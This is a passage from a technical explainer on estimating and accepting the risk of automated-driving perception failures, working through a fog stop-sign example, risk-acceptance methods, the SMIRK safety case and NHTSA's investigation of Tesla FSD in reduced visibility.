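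In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2021) built a network to model when a lidar system misses objects. Experts chose the arrows, for instance from weather to road condition and lighting, and from those to reflections. The probabilities came from about 20,000 recorded examples. For each combination of conditions, the software calculated the share of objects that the system had missed. The team did this separately for each 20 m by 10 m patch of road around the car, because detection gets worse with distance.

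This counting needs enough examples of every combination. If the table for the supervising driver covered three levels of fog, three levels of light, whether the driver is attentive and whether they know the road, it would have 36 rows, and the analyst would have to fill many of them by judgement. A network that included only fog, at two or three levels, would already correct most of the error in the example.

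### Failures that coincide with dangerous situations

The event tree treats each approach to a sign separately, which suits stop signs. Other functions, such as keeping a distance from the car in front, run continuously. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) models these with a driverless car that moves between states over time. Most of the time the car is in normal traffic. When a dangerous situation arises, the car either recognises it at once or overlooks it for a while, and then either crashes or returns to normal. In the simplest version, a crash requires a dangerous situation and a failure to recognise it at the same time, so the perception system can fail much more often than the car is allowed to crash.

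The researchers used drone recordings of German motorways to estimate how often dangerous situations arise. They counted a situation as dangerous if two cars would have been less than 5 s from colliding had the front one braked and the rear one accelerated. These situations lasted about 4 s on average, with an average of 18 s between one and the next. The researchers used a public lidar dataset to estimate roughly how long a detector overlooks an object. They had no data on how often an overlooked situation ends in a crash, so they tried a range of values.

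If the car overlooks one dangerous situation in 10,000, the model gives a probability of almost 2% that it crashes within 9,100 hours, about 30 years of driving at 300 hours a year. If it overlooks five in 10,000, the probability is about 8%. Plain multiplication gives nearly the same results. The car meets about 1.46 million dangerous situations in that time. If it overlooks one in 10,000, and 1.1 in 10,000 of the overlooked situations end in a crash (the lowest value the researchers tried), the probability is 1.6%. The methods agree because the researchers kept every rate constant. They acknowledge that a dangerous environment may also be harder for the car to perceive, but their calculations leave this out.

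The largest effect came from situations that the car recognised correctly. Even if it crashes in only one in a million of these, the probability of a crash within 9,100 hours is more than 80%, because the car recognises nearly every situation correctly. The stop-sign tree omits a similar branch for the 99.5% of approaches that are not in fog. If the classifier missed 0.1% of signs in clear weather and drivers failed to correct 2% of those misses, that branch would add about 150 injuries a year, as many as the fog branch.

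False alarms made almost no difference at the values the researchers tried. How long the car overlooked a situation also made almost no difference, but this is because their model assumes that the probability of a crash does not depend on it. The duration can matter a great deal in practice. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulations, a few more missed frames in a row made a collision certain.

### A range for each factor

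None of the inputs is exact, so the analyst should give each one a range. The ranges here are illustrative, and the last column shows the result when only that factor changes.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs per hour | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 75–300 |
| Approach is in fog | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 60–450 |
| System misses the sign | 2% | 4% | 8% | 75–300 |
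| Driver does not correct | 2% | 10% | 50% | 30–750 |
| Crossing vehicle in conflict | 2% | 5% | 10% | 60–300 |
| Conflict causes injury | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90–210 |

With every factor at its low value, the total is less than one injury a year. With every factor at its high value, it is about 25,000. Either result would require all six estimates to be wrong in the same direction. For a more realistic range, the analyst can assume that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, that the errors are unrelated, and that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If r is a factor's high value divided by its low value, the same ratio for the result, R, is given by

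log R = √[(log r₁)² + (log r₂)² + … + (log r₆)²].

Here R is about 104, and the 90% range runs from roughly 13 to 1,400 injuries a year. The average over all the possibilities is about 360, more than twice the central estimate of 150, because the true number could be much further above 150 than below it. An analyst who reports only the central estimate would understate the injuries to expect.

Halving any one factor halves the result, but the factors contribute unequally to its uncertainty. The driver contributes the most, at 48% of the sum under the square root, compared with 19% for the frequency of fog and 9% for the classifier's miss rate. If a study of real drivers narrowed their range to 5–20%, R would fall from 104 to 37, whereas knowing the classifier's miss rate exactly would reduce it only to 84. With these ranges, a carmaker that has already tested its classifier reasonably well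 would learn more from studying drivers than from testing the classifier further.

In a driverless car, the driver factor is 100% and adds no uncertainty. The 90% range is then about 250 to 7,200 injuries a year, and the frequency of fog contributes most to its width.

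## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable and reducing it

A carmaker needs an acceptance level to decide whether an estimated 150 injuries a year, or one for every two million hours of driving, is low enough for it to sell the speed and stop control. An acceptance level is a limit on harm that someone has chosen, preferably before seeing the estimate. Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023) list several principles for choosing one in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, many of them long established in other industries, and report that carmakers and regulators have not agreed on a single method.

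### Who sets the level

In the EU, manufacturers of driverless vehicles define the acceptance criteria for risk. Under the rule, which the JRC (the European Commission's research centre) quotes in its guidance, they take into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. The JRC adds that they may want to allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles. It also describes adding up the remaining risk from all scenarios and comparing the total with the acceptable limit.

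The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this arrangement when the rule was a draft, and wanted authorities to set the level. Under the European Union's rule, authorities must still be satisfied with the manufacturer's evidence before they approve the vehicle. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

This rule does not cover the supervised car in the fog. A carmaker that relies on ISO 26262 for that car gets an integrity level but no acceptance level, because the standard does not state which risks its authors considered acceptable (*Risk Management Core*).

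### Comparison with human drivers

A system has a positive risk balance if using it causes less harm than driving without it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW applied this to a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. For each level of injury, the condition is

k · λ(system) < λ(human drivers),

where λ is the number of injuries per hour and k is a safety factor greater than 1. They count only crashes that the car itself causes.

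For the sign classifier, the result depends on which injuries the analyst compares. Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers works out at one reported injury every 52,000 hours, so one every two million hours looks nearly 40 times better. But that sets a single kind of crash against all crashes. A fairer comparison is with the same drivers at the same stop signs without the control. Suppose they would fail to stop on 0.2% of foggy approaches and 0.01% of clear ones. With the same crossing traffic as before, the injuries per year for a million cars would be:

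| Weather | With the control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 150 | 75 |
| Clear | 150 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 825 |

The control passes easily overall, even with a safety factor of 2, but it doubles the injuries in fog. A carmaker could truthfully report a positive risk balance while selling a car that is more dangerous in fog than one without the control. Someone has to decide whether benefits in clear weather can make up for the added injuries in fog.

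They also have to decide which drivers to compare the system with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a careful driver is a stricter standard. Restricting the system to easier conditions can also make the standard stricter because, as Werling and colleagues note, human drivers may crash less there too.

### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

Another approach is to keep adding safety measures until the next one costs far too much for the harm it would prevent. DNV's *Risk criteria* (2017) describes risk as a spectrum in which higher risks need more stringent control, with no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable.

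Suppose a map subscription costs €5 per car per year and would prevent 135 of the 150 injuries. For a million cars, that is €5 million a year, or about €37,000 per injury prevented, which few people would call unreasonable. If extra sensors then cost €50 per car per year and prevented 10 of the remaining 15 injuries, preventing each of those injuries would cost €5 million, and the carmaker could argue for adding only the map.

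With this method, someone must still judge how much preventing an injury is worth and how far costs may exceed that value. The result also depends on which measures the engineers thought of. A risk can be as low as practicable and still be too high, so the method also needs an upper limit.

### The quantitative risk norm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose setting a maximum frequency for each class of harm and sharing it among the types of incident that cause it. For every class, the contributions must stay within the budget:

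f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ ≤ f(acceptable)

One type of incident can count toward several budgets. In a made-up example, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The types are defined so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one. The norm can also cover frightening or annoying events, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian.

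Warg and colleagues designed the norm for driverless cars, but it also works for a supervised car if the frequencies account for the driver's corrections. The budgets in the next table are illustrative. A third of each is for missed stop signs in fog, and the rest is for other causes, such as needless stops and signs missed in clear weather.

| Harm per year, for a million cars | Budget for the whole control | Share for missed stop signs in fog | Current estimate |
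|---|---|---|---|
| Light or moderate injury | 60 | 20 | 105 |
| Severe injury | 15 | 5 | 36 |
| Death | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Deaths have to fall the most, by a factor of nine. If the mix of injuries stays the same, the total has to fall from 150 a year to about 17.

The analyst can then work backwards to a requirement that engineers can test. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this for collisions with pedestrians. It sets a separate limit for each range of impact speeds and divides each limit by how often pedestrians appear. For the stop sign, if nothing else in the chain changes, the system may miss at most 0.44% of signs in fog instead of 4%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 670 foggy approaches without a missed sign.

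The analyst must also choose which estimate to compare with the budget. The central estimate was 150 injuries, but the average over all the uncertain inputs was about 360, which would have to fall by a factor of about 22 to meet the budget.

The norm does not set the size of the budgets. Warg and colleagues leave that to society, customers and what the industry has shown to be achievable. Sharing out a budget also raises ethical questions. They warn that a low death toll would hardly be acceptable if all the dead were children because children are harder to avoid hitting. They expect some people to object to a document that permits a certain number of deaths per hour of driving, but argue that existing standards do the same less openly.

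Adding up the contributions is easy to get wrong. ISO 21448 gives an example of turning an acceptable rate of harm into a test target, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* criticises that example for misusing conditional probabilities and leaving out a step that combines risks.

### A legal limit for reading speed signs

In EU law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets a numerical requirement for reading speed limit signs. It covers intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the speed limit and either warns them when they exceed it or tries to keep the car within it. The regulation has no requirement for reading stop signs.

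In a road test, the system must have the correct speed limit over 90% or more of the route's length. The minimum is 80% on each of three road types taken separately: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or dual carriageways. The test is 400 km long, but the testers and the manufacturer can agree to stop after 300 km if the score has settled. Each road type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be driven in darkness. The system may use a map as well as its camera.

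The regulation waives this requirement in weather that affects the visibility of signs, such as fog, heavy rain or snow. It also waives it in blinding sunlight and for signs that are badly damaged or partly covered. A system can therefore pass without reading any signs in fog.

Measuring by distance also hides short errors. If the route includes 100 km of urban roads, a car could have the wrong speed limit throughout twenty villages, each 1 km long, and still pass. A separate test checks that the system can read at least three signs whose positions are not on its map, but allows it until two seconds after the car passes each sign. At 80 km/h, the car is 44 m beyond the sign by then. The car in the example needs to recognise a stop sign 72 m before reaching it.

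These error rates are tolerable because the driver is still driving. If the system misses a lower limit, the driver can see the sign and slow down, as they would in a car without the system. If it misreads 80 as 30, it may slow the car at no more than 3 m/s², and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. They can also switch the system off, although it comes back on the next time they start the car.

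Werling and colleagues make the same argument about lane-keeping. If engineers limit how hard the system can steer, the driver can probably correct the remaining errors, and one failure every 1,000 hours may be acceptable. They add that this reasoning does not work for a system that lets the driver look away.

It doesn't work well for automatic stopping either, because a driver who waits for the car to brake notices the error too late. Suppose the stop control missed 10% of signs in all weathers and drivers failed to correct 2% of the misses. The event tree would then give 15,000 injuries a year, or 750,000 if there were no driver to correct them. This comparison shows that passing the speed-limit test would do little to justify automatic control, although a 10% error by distance is not the same as missing 10% of signs.

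The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds little for now. It requires risk management throughout the life of high-risk AI systems, but Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from this duty. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. At the end of 2026, the duty therefore applies to a car's sign classifier only through vehicle law, and the speed-assistance regulation predates the Act.

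### Reducing the risk and recalculating

Werling and colleagues give three options for each hazard: accept the risk, change what the product does, or require the system to avoid the hazard. They accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead, because it would cause a severe injury only about six times in ten billion hours. In another example, they recommend dropping automatic lane changes because the sensors could not realistically meet the required failure rate.

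The 150 injuries a year from missed stop signs in fog are too many to accept under the norm above. The table shows the effect of each measure on its own. The assumptions are illustrative, and the totals leave out any injuries from the new hazards.

| Measure | Assumption | Injuries a year in fog | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Supplies 90% of missed signs | 15 | Stopping for a sign that is no longer there |
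| Slowing to 50 km/h | Misses fall from 4% to 1%, and injuries per conflict from 50% to 30% | 23 | Collisions from behind, risky overtaking |
| Radar and lidar | Emergency braking for crossing vehicles prevents half the injuries | 75 | Braking for harmless objects |
| Handover to the driver | The car detects the fog on 80% of foggy approaches | 90 | A surprised or unprepared driver |
| Removing the stop function | Drivers miss 0.2% of signs in fog | 75 | Loss of protection in clear weather |

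A map reduces the risk most, but only if the car brakes for signs the camera has not detected and the map fails independently of the camera. Fog can also affect how accurately a car locates itself, as Patel and colleagues mention in their review, and the map doesn't help if the car loses its position in the same fog that hides the sign. The map also contains no temporary signs. If 5% of signs are temporary, there are 22 injuries a year instead of 15, which is over the budget.

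Out-of-date map entries could cancel much of the benefit. Suppose that for every 1,000 real stop signs, a car passes one junction where the sign is gone but still on the map. That would cause up to 300,000 needless stops a year across the fleet. If one in 20,000 of those stops injured someone, there would be 15 extra injuries a year, as many as the missed signs still cause.

Slowing down gives the camera a clearer view of the sign and more frames before the car must brake. At 50 km/h, the car can stop in about 33 m, compared with 72 m at 80 km/h, and the sign has three times as much contrast at 33 m as at 72 m. The camera also gets about 144 frames between 100 m and the last point for braking, compared with 38 at 80 km/h. Engineers would have to repeat the tests at the lower speed to find the new miss rate.

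A driver who waits for the car to brake gains less. The control would start braking about 19 m from the line. If the driver notices at that point that the car is not braking, and reacts within 1 s, the car still crosses the line at 42 km/h.

The risk from behind seems manageable at this visibility. A driver approaching from behind at 80 km/h closes the gap by only about 24 m while reacting and slowing to 50 km/h, but would need 94 m to stop behind a stationary car. However, some drivers will overtake without being able to see far enough to do it safely. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* proposes limiting a car's driving decisions according to outside conditions and what the car can do. The car must first detect the fog, so this measure is less dependable than it appears in the table.

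**Radar and lidar** can't read the printed face of a sign. Lidar might recognise the outline of a stop sign, but fog scatters its light too. These sensors are more useful for detecting the crossing car, unless a hedge or building hides it.

Werling and colleagues explain how several sensors can together achieve a low error rate. In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. If their errors are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure.

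Fog undermines the assumption that the sensors fail independently, because it affects both the camera and the lidar. If neither detects a crossing car, the radar is outvoted and the vehicle does not brake. Letting the radar trigger braking on its own would solve this, but then every false radar detection could cause a needless stop.

**Handing over to the driver** has limited benefit because drivers miss signs in fog too. Of the 90 remaining injuries, 60 happen after a handover and 30 when the car has not detected the fog. A driver may need 10 s to take over, so the car has to request a handover when it enters the fog, well before it can detect the sign. Drivers who get requests in every patch of mist may start ignoring them.

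**Removing the stop function** would halve injuries in fog without the need to detect fog. But on the earlier assumptions, it would raise injuries in clear weather from 150 to 750. Switching the function off only in fog would avoid that increase, but it would require detecting fog, and a driver may forget that the function is off.

With these figures, the map is the best single measure, and slowing down could cover some of the temporary signs missing from it. The carmaker would still have to recalculate the needless stops, because the injuries they cause count toward the same injury limit.

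### Arguing the result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Carmakers rarely publish theirs, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator and is designed to avoid hitting pedestrians. Radar detects an object in the car's path, and a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian.

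The researchers identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which they considered highly controllable because the driver can brake, or it could brake for no reason, which the driver has almost no chance to counteract. Their main requirement covers both hazards by stating that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

They then set numerical requirements for objects that the car would reach in under four seconds. These include:

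- The network must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
- It must produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image.

The limit on sequences comes closest to counting errors per approach, although five images cover only half a second at ten images a second. At that rate, the limit on false detections would still allow one every 100 seconds, far too many if the car braked for each one. SMIRK therefore brakes only if the radar has also found an object, and a second network rejects images that look unlike the training data.

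The evidence follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 documents and other items, from the requirements to the test results. A table links each requirement for the network to the data needed to support it. The researchers simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They used different pedestrian figures for training and final testing, so the network could not pass by recognising figures from its training. Engineers from the partner organisations also inspected the requirements line by line.

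The SMIRK team followed the ISO 21448 process, in which developers either accept the remaining risk as small enough or change the system and test again. But the team did not derive its requirements from an acceptable number of injuries. For example, it took its 93% accuracy target from the AMLAS guidance and tested whether the system met it. Readers can therefore tell whether SMIRK meets its requirements, but not how many people it would injure while meeting them.

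Borg and colleagues limit their claim to clear daylight on simple rural roads, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Excluding other traffic is important because a following car is what makes needless braking so dangerous. They state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also acknowledge that simulated data is a particularly weak source of examples of things that are not pedestrians, which matters most for needless braking.

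A safety case for the sign classifier could use the same structure, but its operating conditions would have to include fog and following traffic. It could start from the limit of one death a year and derive the 0.44% miss rate from it, with the foggy test approaches as evidence. It would also have to justify the assumption that drivers correct nine out of ten misses. If they corrected only half, the miss rate would have to be five times lower.

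## Checking the analysis against crashes and road data

The safety case for the stop control would depend on estimates, such as drivers correcting nine out of ten misses. Once customers have the cars, the carmaker can compare each estimate with what happens on the road. The table starts from the original estimate of 150 injuries a year in fog for a million cars.

| Assumption | What to count after release | What the car can record by itself |
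|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of approaches are in fog | Approaches to stop signs in each visibility band | Place, time and speed, but visibility only roughly |
| The system misses 4% of signs in fog or confirms them too late | Signs it has not confirmed by 72 m | Late confirmations, but not signs it never detects |
| Drivers fail to correct 10% of misses | Missed signs where the car crosses the line without stopping | The driver's braking, but not that it corrected a miss |
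| A crossing vehicle is in conflict in 5% of the remaining cases | Near misses at junctions | Emergency braking and swerving, but not a near miss that nobody noticed |
| Half of the conflicts injure someone | Crashes and injuries | The impact and the airbags, but not the injuries |
| Needless stops injure few people | Stops where there is no sign, and crashes from behind | The braking, but not that it was needless |

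### Signs that leave no record

A late confirmation is easy to log, because the car eventually detects the sign and can work out how far away it was. If the classifier never detects the sign, the log looks the same as it would on a road without one.

A map can reveal a missed stop sign if other cars have reported the sign at that junction on clear days and a car approaching in fog reports none. The classifier should keep running after the driver brakes, so that engineers can check whether it would have confirmed the sign by 72 m. A temporary sign at roadworks may not be on any map, in which case only a person can spot the miss, such as a driver who complains or an engineer who watches the video.

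Phantom signs have the opposite problem, because the car logs the stops they cause as ordinary stops. A stop may have been for a phantom sign if the driver pressed the accelerator to override it, or if the map shows no sign at that spot.

Without a map, nearly all the misses would go unnoticed. When a driver corrects a miss, the braking looks like normal driving, and most uncorrected misses happen at empty junctions. Only 300 of the estimated 60,000 misses a year involve another vehicle, so a carmaker that learned of misses only from conflicts would know of at most one in 200.

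With a map, the fleet can supply far more evidence than any pre-release test programme. If one car in a hundred uploads its data, the carmaker gets 15,000 foggy approaches a year. That is enough to measure a 4% miss rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, if the approaches are independent. But the cars have to upload a random selection of approaches. If they send data only after hard braking, the sample leaves out every miss that didn't lead to hard braking.

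### The US investigation of Tesla

An investigation of Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, shows how much of this information can be missing in practice. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision, using only cameras to sense the road. NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects that fog, sun glare or airborne dust has degraded its view, and whether it warns the driver in time. The investigation does not cover sign reading.

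NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD on (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one of them the car killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and the estimated number of vehicles covered had risen from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

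NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA does not give the warning times in seconds. A car at 80 km/h covers the driver's 94 m stopping distance in 4.2 s, so a warning in the last second or two before impact would come too late to prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle.

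In a hazard analysis, the hazard here would be that the car keeps driving towards a vehicle or pedestrian it has not detected. Two functional insufficiencies contribute to it. The system cannot make out the vehicle, and it does not detect that its view is poor. In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026 it described a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, which is closer to the second insufficiency and easier to test. But an analyst who used the newer wording as the hazard would overlook cases where the car detects the fog, warns the driver and still hits the vehicle in front.

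Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, and the other six would still have happened. Nine crashes is also a small sample. Even if they were a random selection of all such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the update could affect would run from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and the updated software, and in March 2026 it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

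### The July 2026 request, step by step

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Many of them correspond to a step in a hazard analysis.

| Step | What NHTSA requested | Equivalent for the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the limits | Conditions in which FSD stays on, conditions in which it hands over, and conditions it cannot recognise | Whether the control stays on when visibility is below 100 m |
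| Measuring errors | Maximum distance for classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the system confirms the sign by 72 m |
| Rating controllability | Times from the obscured area coming into view to recognition, warning and switching off | Whether the driver still has room to stop |
| Estimating exposure | Monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model | Number of approaches with the control on |
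| Checking for new hazards | Changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and any effect on missed detections | Whether fewer phantom signs means more missed ones |
| Checking the result | Expected and actual fall in the crash rate after each update | Injuries before and after an update |

The maximum classification distance could make the system look better than it is. If a system can classify a car at 90 m on its best attempt but usually only at 50 m, the maximum is of little use to someone who needs 72 m. An analyst would want the distance by which the system has classified the car on nearly every approach, at a stated visibility. NHTSA asks Tesla for the visibility range or fog density for each figure, if Tesla knows it.

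The question about conditions that FSD cannot recognise has a similar limit, since Tesla can list only those it has already discovered. It is still useful, because a known blind spot that produces no warning needs a different remedy from one that the system detects and reports.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the driver. In 2024 an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. An analyst who had rated controllability before the update would have to rate it again. NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. One is Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which gives a driver who believes it less reason to take over in fog.

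### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Much of what Tesla told NHTSA is confidential. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing its answers on reduced visibility would help competitors, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later reply that has no public version.

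Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. That claim does not cover fog. Musk has also defended the removal of radar, which Tesla began in 2021. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he argued that no such radar existed and that adding ordinary radar would make the car less safe. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

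Electrek's headline refers to an internal document that Tesla gave NHTSA during the first phase. NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has requested the test records and messages behind it. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers had found.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on crash data and the effects of updates. The August deadline still applied to the requests on mileage, unrecognised conditions and classification distance. In early December the investigation was still open, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

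### Why nine crashes do not give a rate

Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles gives one crash per 356,000 vehicles. This rate is a poor measure of the risk in fog, because a car that never drives in fog counts as much as one that drives through it every morning.

Miles driven in poor visibility would be a better denominator. Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost* reports that Tesla's finance chief put the total driven with FSD at more than six billion miles in October 2025. Nobody has published how many of those miles were in fog, glare or dust, so the next table uses three illustrative values for their share of the total. It also shows the result if the nine crashes are only a third of the true number.

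| Share of miles in poor visibility | Miles in poor visibility | Miles per crash, if there were 9 | Miles per crash, if there were 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 million | 670,000 | 220,000 |
| 0.5% | 30 million | 3.3 million | 1.1 million |
| 2% | 120 million | 13 million | 4.4 million |

The highest figure is 60 times the lowest, and nothing in the public papers rules out either. Even if the mileage were known exactly and every crash were reported, nine crashes would be compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance. The nine also include the four crashes that prompted the investigation. Regulators open cases when they notice a cluster, so a rate that includes the cluster may be too high.

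Tesla's answer on mileage would only partly solve the problem. NHTSA requested figures by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, and only from July 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Its definition of reduced visibility also covers only conditions that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the road ahead, so it would exclude foggy drives on which FSD worked well, which the analyst also needs to calculate a rate.

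Monthly crash totals have the same weakness. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. The record could mean that the systems had become more dangerous or that people were using them more.

### Crashes missing from the count

A standing NHTSA order requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, some within one day of learning of them and others within five. Tesla reported the fatal crash in the investigation on 27 June 2024, 212 days after it happened on 28 November 2023. The delay alone does not prove a breach, because the deadline depends on when Tesla learned of the crash.

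Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

A separate audit deals with late reports. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asks about outages in the flow of vehicle data, communication faults in the cars, and older data sources that had failed to identify crashes as intended. Tesla listed a data privacy request or an employee's verbal notification as the source of some reports, which suggests that automatic monitoring misses some crashes.

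Drivers' complaints could fill some of the gaps, but NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none for the visibility case. NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla's responses, and of the other seven from mandatory reports or the media.

Complaints have been far more useful in another investigation of FSD. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) concerns possible traffic violations, including how FSD responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. By December 2025 NHTSA had documented 80 violations, 62 from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla and four from the media, according to Electrek (2026). In January Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day.

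A carmaker that relies on complaints will probably hear about a smaller share of the classifier's errors in fog than in clear weather, because a driver in fog may never learn that there was a stop sign.

### Revising the analysis after an event

If a car with the stop control runs a stop sign in fog and injures someone, the analyst first has to check whether the harm pathway was on the list.

If it was, the injury counts towards the total for that pathway. Suppose the carmaker has reduced the estimate to 17 injuries a year for a million cars and has sold 100,000. It should expect 1.7 injuries in the first year. If the estimate is right, the chance of five or more is 3%. If the carmaker hears about only half of all injuries, it should expect 0.85 reports, and the chance of five or more falls to 0.2%. Five reports would therefore be stronger evidence that the estimate is too low. The carmaker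 should decide before release at how many reports it will switch off the function in fog, so that it cannot move the limit afterwards.

Data on the earlier steps help to show which estimate was wrong. If the system misses no more signs than predicted but injuries are three times as common as predicted, the error is more likely to be in the figures for drivers or crossing traffic. The estimate of 90 injuries a year for handing over to the driver assumes that the car detects the fog in time on 80% of foggy approaches. If road data showed that warnings often came late, as in the Tesla crashes, and that the car detected the fog in time on only 30% of approaches, the estimate would rise to about 128.

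A single event is enough reason to add a missing pathway to the list, even if the pathway is too rare to change the total. The analyst then has to give the pathway a share of the acceptable risk, possibly from the allowance for overlooked situations, and check whether the same cause could lead to other hazards. The event can involve another carmaker's cars. For example, after reading NHTSA's findings, an analyst of the stop control should make sure the list includes the case where the control stays on in fog, doesn't detect that its view is poor, and so doesn't warn the driver. The same weakness could make the car miss a lower speed limit.

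The new entry should be broad enough to cover future events as well as the one that prompted it. For example, "the control is on and the camera cannot see far enough for the vehicle to stop" covers fog, glare and dust, whereas "fog at dusk at a junction with a hedge on the left" would seem too rare to need action.

A software update does not justify removing the event from the record. The analyst should keep the old estimate until data from updated cars show an improvement.

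Engineers can also search the fleet's recordings for approaches where the classifier missed a sign in the same way and nobody was hurt. If they find 40 such misses in a random sample of foggy approaches, they can estimate how often the error occurs to within about a third, which they couldn't do from the crash alone.
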